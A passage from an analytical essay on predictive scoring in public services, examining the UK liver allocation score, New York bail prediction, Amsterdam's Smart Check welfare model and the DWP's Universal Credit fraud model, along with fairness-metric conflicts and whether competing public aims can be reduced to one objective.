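where $S_T(t)$ is the predicted chance that the patient is alive $t$ years after receiving this liver, and $S_W(t)$ is the chance that they are alive after $t$ years without a transplant. Each integral is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient can expect to live. The score is the difference.

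The integrals stop at five years because the developers had data for that long and not for longer. Two invented patients show the effect.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years in the next five, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected years in the next five, without it | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.5** | **2.5** |
| Expected years in total, with the transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Expected years in total, without it | 4 | 2.5 |
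| **Gain over a lifetime** | **31** | **12.5** |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years. A patient group warned the service about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the case in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), drawing on a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi said in that investigation that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it.

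Narayanan and colleagues also noticed that the five-year limit makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the second integral. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first integral comes to roughly 4.5 years for most groups. The service had chosen to rank patients by benefit rather than need, but the limit produced a ranking close to one based on need.

Whether younger patients have a grievance therefore depends partly on which goal the service should pursue. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the score redirected livers from younger to older patients, that death rates evened out across ages, and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. These results seem like a success if the goal is to meet need, but a mistake if the goal is lifetime benefit, which is how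 most people would understand "life-years gained". Trivedi's complaint would be serious under either goal, because it concerns young patients who are already very ill.

#### The cancer patients

The score also predicted that, all else equal, patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it, and for the first three years the scheme rarely offered cancer patients a liver. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the anomaly arose because the developers built separate models for the two groups from separate data sources, so nobody could see it by reading either model's coefficients. The service revised the score in October 2022 to correct the problem.

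A reader who commented on Narayanan and colleagues' essay called it "very over the top". The reader cited a reply in *The Lancet* in which Raj and colleagues write that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The reader also noted that the rule before 2018 was a statistical formula too. These points are fair, but they don't explain why changing one patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" should lengthen the predicted survival. A better target would not have prevented this fault, because the models predicted their existing target wrongly.

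#### The service's answer

The BBC reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives.

Its own figures give that claim mixed support. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, between 10% and 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list before 2018. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival a year after the operation has not changed significantly. It is hard to attribute these results to the score, because the period includes the pandemic and the scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time as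 it introduced the score.

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025 and asked patients which goal it should pursue. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* policy (2025), in force from that October, kept the national scheme. In July 2026, its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the benefit score as the way it matches livers to patients.

The service has moved faster on hearts. Until December 2026, children ranked behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. On 2 December, after pressure from doctors and families, the service announced that children would get significantly higher priority for suitable adult hearts, as The News International reported in *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

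#### Would a longer horizon help?

Counting a whole lifetime would remove the penalty that the five-year limit imposes on the young, but it would put older patients at a disadvantage. With the invented figures above, the 60-year-old would lose to almost any young adult, and older patients would soon complain to a service that adopted the new target. Predictions over thirty years would also be much less reliable. A better target would make the formula match the stated goal, but people would still disagree about the goal.

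Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting more data, or adding a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients roughly in line with what society thinks is right. They dislike a third option, dropping age from the inputs. The constraint differs from a better prediction because it adds a second aim alongside the score. The scheme already does this in places. Children and people with sudden liver failure go on separate priority lists. A random draw sets aside about 10% of the livers in the main adult scheme for patients with certain less common conditions, and the service ranks these patients by waiting time.

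They worry more broadly that predictive scores favour utilitarian ethics because totals are easy to calculate. Many people feel that someone born with liver disease has a stronger claim than someone who drank heavily, but no committee wants to put a number on the difference. They don't reject the utilitarian view, and they accept that some algorithm is probably necessary here, but they want the public to choose the ethics deliberately. This objection is to how the service chose its target, so it would apply to a lifetime target too.

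### Bail in New York

Bail decisions provide the best evidence on the other side. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. This gives software an unusually clear outcome to predict, and the legislature chose it.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases to predict this risk, then simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined the decisions. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, which means strict and lenient judges see similar people. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulated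 jailing those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results with that judge's.

In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, but the researchers also checked other offences, and every category fell, including violent crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

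Optimizing for one measure does not have to worsen the outcomes it leaves out. The model predicted only missed court dates, but violent crime fell as well, probably because the same defendants tend to be at high risk of both, and judges were releasing many of them while jailing safer people. When human decisions are that far from the Pareto frontier, a system can improve on several goals at once.

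#### What the judges might have wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons because of what they call *omitted-payoff bias*. A judge may care about things that the model doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial inequality. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old who is fairly likely to miss a hearing, because the defendant would lose a first job in jail. The comparison counts the release as a bad prediction, but the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it.

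The researchers responded by testing the omitted aims that they could measure, and the gains remained. They could test for harms such as a lost job or a child left without a carer only if someone had recorded them. The figures also come from a simulation, and real judges might ignore a score or use it selectively.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tried to distinguish judges' prediction errors from differences in their priorities. His method tests whether a judge's decisions could be explained by accurate predictions of risk combined with the judge's own preferences. For at least 20% of judges in New York City, they could not, according to Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Those judges were making systematic mistakes about risk. The estimate is a minimum, so other judges may have made such mistakes too. But a good part of what looks like error in the bail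 data could still come from judges pursuing other goals.

Judges' aims are not always admirable, either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the same random assignment of cases to estimate how risky Black and white defendants in New York City were. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. An agency that rejects a score for omitting some aims should check how well its officials have served those aims.

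A better target would do less for bail than it did for health care. Missed court dates are a reasonable measure of what the law requires courts to assess, and the records of them are reliable. People who object to jailing someone on this score alone believe the decision involves other things, so more accurate data on missed hearings would not answer their objection. The city could widen the target to include violent offences and lost jobs, but it would then have to state how many lost jobs it would accept to prevent one assault. Judges currently make that tradeoff case by case and never write it down.

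## Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Even with a sensible target and reliable records, a benefits agency using a given model can usually catch more errors only by lowering the threshold, which also flags more innocent people. Among the 10,000 claims, flagging 600 people was better than flagging nobody only if a missed error was more than twice as bad as a false accusation. According to the third premise, a ratio like this is a value judgment, and readers can check that claim by looking at the calculation that uses the ratio.

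### The best threshold

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability $p$ of containing a serious error. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, counting everything the agency cares about, whether or not it has a price. If the agency flags the claim, the chance that it has flagged an innocent person is $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is the better choice when

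$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold.

| Compared with a false flag, a missed error is | Flag when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| a tenth as bad | 91% |
| equally bad | 50% |
| twice as bad | 33% |
| ten times as bad | 9% |

Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it belongs in the second row, and few claims have a probability above 50%. The system that flagged 600 people was right about a third of them, so flagging the whole batch broke even at a ratio of two.

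The first row matches the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Most people would want a similar weighting when a court decides whether to send someone to prison, but hardly anyone would want it when an agency decides whether to phone someone about a missing payslip.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are right, that all missed errors are equally bad and that a correct flag costs nothing. An agency can relax these assumptions, for instance by counting a £5,000 error as worse than a £50 one, but it must then set more costs.

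A threshold that depends on staffing also implies a ratio between the harm of a missed error and the harm of a false flag. If the agency stops at the 600th claim on its list, and that claim has a 20% chance of containing an error, investigating it makes sense only if a missed error is at least four times as bad as a false flag. The managers may never have considered whether they agree with that ratio.

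### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science made much the same argument long before machine learning. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

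Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Predictive software makes this division fairly easy, since data scientists can provide the probabilities and managers can choose the threshold. An agency would probably do well to work this way. But Jeffrey's reply doesn't count against the third premise, because he agreed that acting on a probability requires values. He and Rudner disagreed about whether the scientist has to supply them.

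Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that values also affect research before anyone has a probability to report. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumours. Pathologists are more likely to exaggerate the danger if they count borderline slides as malignant, and more likely to understate it if they count them as benign.

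Benefit records have borderline cases too. A caseworker who is unsure whether an old application was suspicious still has to tick a box, and the model learns from the answer. If nearly all the records are clear, this matters little and Jeffrey's division of labour works well.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to make these choices carefully. Its Smart Check model screened welfare applications and picked out those that seemed to need investigation. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigative journalists obtained the code and had the city run tests for them. They found that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated, while avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and doing better than its caseworkers.

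The city recognised that both kinds of mistake hurt people. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, explains that people who receive money they aren't entitled to can end up in debt, and that investigations can be unpleasant for people who are entitled to the money.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, or features, about each application, such as the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None stated gender or ethnic background, although the designers knew that some might act as stand-ins for them. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and a third employee made the final decision. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon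 applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so investigations burdened even the applicants they cleared.

The training data came from past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which applications had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, which is the problem Douglas described.

#### Four verdicts on one model

The city compared the model's mistakes across groups, and there are several ways to do that. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

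| Measure | What it compares | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Share wrongly flagged, among those the model flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

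The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

The *false positive share* and the *false positive rate* are easy to confuse. The share is the number of people the model wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, while the rate divides the same number by only the people who should not have been flagged. Someone with nothing wrong in their application would want to know the rate, since it gives their chance of a needless investigation.

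The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. A defender of the false discovery rate could reply that equalising it makes flags equally likely to be correct in every group, so investigators have no reason to take flags on one group more seriously than flags on another. Data about applicants cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every number in the table and still differ on which measure to equalise.

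### Why the measures conflict

The measures conflict because the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that did not need investigating. By this calculation, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Caseworkers judged which applications needed investigating, so this difference could reflect bias.

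Smaller numbers make the conflict easier to follow. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 serious errors in group A and 20 in group B. If the agency's system finds 80% of the errors in each group, it finds 40 in A and 16 in B. The agency can then try to make its false alarms fair in three ways.

| What the agency equalises | People wrongly flagged (A, B) | False discovery rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False positive share (A, B) |
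|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 10, 4 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 10%, 4% |
| False positive rate | 5, 8 | 11%, 33% | 10%, 10% | 5%, 8% |
| False positive share | 6, 6 | 13%, 27% | 12%, 7.5% | 6%, 6% |

In the first row, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get one. In the second row, innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag in group B is three times as likely to be wrong. The third row shows Amsterdam's choice, which wrongly flags six people in each group. Because group A has only 50 innocent people and group B has 80, an innocent person in group A is still more likely to be flagged.

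Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) put the general relationship into one equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. In the notation used here,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

where $p$ is now the share of a group with an error, FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the share of errors that the system misses. If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same FDR and FNR, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never finds an error.

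Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements. Scores should match actual rates in every group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. People with the outcome should have the same average score in every group, and so should people without it. No score can meet all three requirements unless the outcome is equally common in every group or the predictions are perfect.

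Perfect equality on all the measures is impossible, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it describes it as a game of whack-a-mole in which fixing one measure always worsens another. An agency can even equalise both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate if it accepts unequal results elsewhere. In the example with two invented groups, it could hold these rates at 5% and 20% respectively for both groups, but it would then find only 20% of the errors in group A and 80% of those in group B. Whether that is unfair to honest taxpayers or a favour to group A is again a question about values.

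### Reweighting and the pilot

Amsterdam tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and human experts re-examined the ones it flagged. On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

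To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city had tried to correct only nationality biases.

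In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the model to screen real applications. Its biases were now reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it had a higher false positive share for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones. Investigations went up instead of down, and they were barely more likely than before to find anything. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, by which time the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros. A council of welfare recipients that the city had consulted had sharply criticised the idea.

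#### What 0.56 meant

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. If Smart Check's scores had been accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 would have meant treating a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But suspicious applications were much more common in the training data than in practice. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

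A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If half of the training cases and 7% of real ones needed investigating, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% probability that a case needs investigating. A threshold of 0.56 would then treat a missed case as roughly ten times as bad as a needless investigation. A manager reading "0.56" might suppose nearly the opposite, and this weighting goes against the city's aim of investigating fewer people.

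Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it has no comparably simple explanation for the reversed bias. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the conflict between fairness measures made Smart Check fail. Any model that did no better than the caseworkers would have been hard to justify, however the city had measured fairness.

### When fairness costs little accuracy

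The proofs concern conflicts between different measures of fairness. Whether fairness also reduces accuracy is a separate question, and sometimes it hardly does. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) studied this in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*. Their cases included mental health support for people who had been in jail, housing inspections, students at risk of dropping out and fundraising for schools.

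In each case a model ranked people or places by need, and the programme could help only a limited number. The researchers chose a separate cutoff for each group, rather than taking the top of the whole list, so that the programme reached the same share of those in need in every group. This greatly reduced the disparities, while the share of chosen cases that really needed help barely changed. A likely reason is that cases just above and just below a cutoff have similar chances of needing help, so swapping some of them has little effect on that share.

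This is good evidence against an agency's claim that it would have to give up too much to be fair, but it doesn't settle which kind of fairness the agency should choose. The researchers chose equal coverage of people in need, which suits a programme that offers help. When a programme investigates people, the people investigated may care more about the false positive rate.

Separate cutoffs also depart from the threshold formula. If false flags are equally harmful in every group, and missed cases are too, the formula gives one threshold for everyone, so an agency that uses two must value equality for its own sake. Many agencies do, although discrimination law may limit how they can act on that value. They also need to know each person's group, and the British government often lacks this information about its benefit claimants.

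### Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in these requests. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the model scores each request, and those above a threshold go to a caseworker. The department withholds the money until the caseworker has responded.

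DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports figures for the year to March 2025. Its headline claim is that the model is about three times better at identifying fraud than random selection, meaning that caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often in the requests the model rated high-risk as in a comparison sample.

The assessment says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably the department sampled the same fraction of each group, which would amount to choosing requests at random. The sample can't have been half high-risk and half low-risk, because its fraud rate would then be at least half that of the high-risk group, and the model could be at most twice as good.

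Even so, a ratio of 2.9 doesn't show how many referrals were false alarms. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 94% of the model's referrals would be wrong. If 20% were fraudulent, about 58% would be wrong. The threshold formula can't be applied without that probability.

#### A good outcome

The department also had to decide how to define fair treatment of groups. It compared how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals proved correct, and called the outcome "good" when the two figures were consistent, so that a group referred more often also had a higher share of correct referrals. The department considers a referral correct if a caseworker then refuses the advance, so referring an honest claimant who failed to produce the right document would presumably count as correct.

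Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department had the data to test. It also compared some other groups. In the table, a figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely in that group as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct | Consistent, according to the department? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Yes |
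| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | No |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | No |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | No |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Yes |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Yes |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and was right about them just over half as often. It referred people aged 66 or older 49 times as often, although they made up 0.1% of the data. These results are hard to defend on any measure, and the department accepts that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

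The nationality result depends more on the choice of measure. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, so the model would count as fair under one common definition, which requires equal false discovery rates. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so wrongly delayed requests were more than twice as large a share of all their requests. This is inconsistent under the department's own standard, so on this point the department applied a stricter test than equal false discovery rates.

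The same standard was too lenient for couples. Both figures were below 1, so the department treated the result as good. Suppose that 40% of referrals of single claimants were correct. Only about 10% of referrals of couples would then have been correct, and the rest would have involved legitimate requests. From the same number of requests, the model would have wrongly referred about 75 couples for every 60 single claimants, even though it referred couples less often overall. The 40% is invented, but couples would be wrongly referred more often than single claimants whenever the true figure is above about 21%.

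The standard fails here because the share of referrals that prove correct measures how well the model picks people within a group, not how common fraud is in that group. The model seems to have picked badly among couples.

#### The department's defence

The department has a reasonable case for using some model. In the year to March 2025 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. If it checked nobody, fraudsters would soon notice, and if it demanded full evidence from everyone, every honest claimant would face an extra step before getting money they need quickly. A model that finds fraud three times as often as random selection lets the department check fewer people for each fraud it stops.

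The safeguards are better than those in many such systems. A caseworker makes every decision, without seeing the score or knowing that the model referred the request. The department also mixes in some low-risk requests so caseworkers don't assume everyone they see is suspicious. Refusing an advance doesn't decide the person's claim for Universal Credit, and they can ask for another advance. Legitimate requests that the model referred had a median delay of one day, the same as for the department's other fraud checks.

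These facts reduce the harm of a false positive, but the claimant still loses time even if a caseworker overrules the model. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even one day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because the rent is due. The National Audit Office adds that people referred by the model have to find and supply more evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often.

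#### What the model saved

The model has saved less than the attention to it might suggest. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 of the requests it identified, so it saved at most about £700 per rejected request. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million and notes that the department has no estimate of the model's cost, because it can't separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

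In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that the rejected requests come to less than 0.2% of advances a year. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

Direct savings leave out any fraud that the model deterred. Schofield says that before the department tightened its controls, it faced around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth between £100 million and £150 million. The department's estimate for the year to March 2025 was between nothing and £60 million. But Schofield credits the controls as a whole, and the department has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud exactly, so the model may have deterred a great deal of fraud or hardly any.

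The department promised to retrain the model, and Trendall understood that an assessment of its effectiveness would follow in 2026. In July the permanent secretary wrote about that assessment to the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, which published the letter in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

The following month an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what proportion of those referrals proved justified. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no numbers. The answer may be accurate, since a caseworker's review is not a fraud investigation. But if the department doesn't count reviews as investigations, its answer leaves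 out false alarms that led only to a needless review.

### From advances to whole claims

The department is now testing AI on a much larger group of people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports that a model is helping to choose existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. A year earlier, the National Audit Office reported that the department was developing a model to find and correct errors in Universal Credit claims. This may be the same model.

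In a Targeted Case Review, an agent looks through a claim, asks for evidence and may interview the claimant. Until now the department has chosen most cases using rules based on signs of a higher risk of error, and some at random.

Missed cases matter far more here than with advances. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at £6.7 billion in the year to March 2026, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit. A flag can also help some claimants. *Targeted Case Review*, by the Welfare Benefits Unit, a British advice charity, explains that a claim may be at risk of being wrong because the claimant is getting too little. A review could bring that claimant more money.

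A false positive also costs the department money when it leads to a review. Between September 2024 and March 2025, a contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 cases for around £42 million, or about £270 each. If the department counted only this expense and the money it could save, it would review a claim with a one-in-ten chance of being overpaid whenever the overpayment was likely to exceed about £2,700. That threshold would be higher if the department also counted the stress of a needless review.

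## Whether conflicting public aims can be written as one objective

A needless review costs £270 and causes stress, and the Department for Work and Pensions would have to express that stress in pounds to add the two together. It could pick a figure, but people disagree about whether any figure could be the right one. If public aims share a scale, the case against single scores is much weaker, because a careful agency could measure each aim on that scale and add up the results.

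### Relief work and war production

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, thought that a government agency's aims often conflict, a point he made in *Public Administration*, a textbook he wrote with Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) takes two examples from the book. The Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed Americans in the Depression, had to choose between "pump priming", or spending to stimulate the economy, and immediate help for people out of work. Building a dam, for instance, sends much of the money to suppliers of cement and machinery, while clearing a park spends nearly all of it on wages. The War Production Board, which directed American industry in the Second World War, had to balance war goals against civilian needs.

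Simon and his co-authors thought that two conflicting public aims could seldom be reconciled by appealing to a larger purpose that both serve. Officials therefore *satisfice*, Simon's word for settling on something good enough, and they revise their goals as well as their methods as they go. Farrell and Shalizi add the political scientist Charles Lindblom's observation that much of the coordination in government comes from officials adjusting to one another rather than from orders at the top.

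Benjamin Recht says that "you can't optimize a trade-off". In a longer passage quoted in Farrell's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, he says that once people can't agree on a cost function, it isn't clear what they gain from the machinery of optimisation. Farrell gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground, which would please parents, or a fire station, which would make businesses less likely to burn down. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Is Optimization Possible?* similarly says that trade-offs between average and extreme performance are generally subjective, so "optimization is not meaningful".

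Taken literally, Recht's slogan is wrong. Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, study how to do what it rules out. They start with the set $P$ of options on the Pareto frontier, add a *preference function* $g$ that scores each of them, and look for

$$\max_{x \in P} g(x).$$

However, somebody has to supply $g$. If the mayor supplies it, a computer can find the mayor's favourite option, but if parents and shopkeepers supply different functions, it can find a different favourite for each group. Recht is right in his longer statement, which is about people who disagree over the cost function.

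Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) write in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* that engineers often combine objectives using equal or other fixed weights when nobody has stated a preference. They think this is risky and propose training a model to do well whatever the weights turn out to be. That is a sensible precaution, but protecting against the worst case is also a choice, as it was when the agency ranked offices by their lowest score.

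### What "incommensurable" means

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This sounds impossible to people used to numbers, because one number is always larger than another unless they are equal. People often use the word more loosely, to mean only that choosing between two aims is painful.

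Suppose the councillors cannot say whether the playground or the fire station is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the playground, such as adding a bench, should make it the better choice. If the councillors still can't say which is better with the bench added, the options were not equal to begin with.

No single score can represent that state of affairs. Let $P$ be the playground, $P^+$ the playground with a bench and $F$ the fire station. If neither $P$ nor $F$ is better, the score $u$ has to make them equal. The bench is an improvement, so

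$$u(P^+) > u(P) = u(F),$$

and the playground with the bench comes out ahead of the fire station, which is exactly what the councillors were unwilling to say.

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes between options that lack a common unit and options that cannot be compared. Playgrounds and fire stations have no common unit, yet nearly everyone would agree that a well-equipped fire station is better than one rusty swing. Chang also argues that options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. The fact that two aims are very different is therefore not enough to show that nobody can rank them.

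A sceptic can reply that the councillors don't know enough, and that with better figures on local fires they might find that the station was the better choice. The bench example doesn't rule out this explanation, and philosophers still debate it.

*Trade-Offs Versus Optimization* (2020) describes ethics as setting priorities among competing considerations, as opposed to working out what is good and producing as much of it as possible. The post acknowledges that many people will ask how the two differ, since someone who sets priorities consistently seems to be maximising something. There is a proof that, in one sense, they are.

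### The consistent chooser

A person choosing from a finite list of options acts as if maximising a single number, even if they have never thought of one, provided they can compare any two options (*completeness*) and their preferences satisfy *transitivity*, which rules out cycles. This is the simplest *representation theorem*. To prove it, we score each option by counting the options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If $x$ is better than $y$, then $x$ is at least as good as every option that $y$ is at least as good as. The count for $x$ also includes $x$ itself, which the count for $y$ does not, so $x$ has the higher score.

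Those scores rank options but give no exchange rates. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern went further by considering gambles and adding two conditions. *Continuity* means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. *Independence* means that mixing the same chance of something into two gambles should not reverse a preference between them. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of one quantity, called *utility*.

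The utility scale comes from the person's own choices. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If a manager is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. Stress, delay and lost money can all go on this scale without a natural unit for them.

A public agency has good reason to trade off its aims at a consistent rate. Suppose a benefits agency will spend up to £500 on extra checks to prevent one false accusation in its northern office but only £100 in its southern one. If it moves £500 from north to south, it will falsely accuse one more person in the north and five fewer in the south. Four fewer people are falsely accused overall, on the same budget. This is an improvement however bad a false accusation is, provided it is equally bad in both places.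 An agency that refuses to state an exchange rate between money and false accusations may still have one, and it may well have several that contradict each other.

### Pricing what nobody sells

Cost-benefit analysis applies the same reasoning to government as a whole. It starts from the premise that designing policy means choosing between competing objectives. The economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, says economists are right about this in *No free lunches but plenty of cheap ones* (2016). A council that builds the playground accepts some extra risk of fire, even if nobody records it. Analysts make that risk explicit and try to price it consistently across government.

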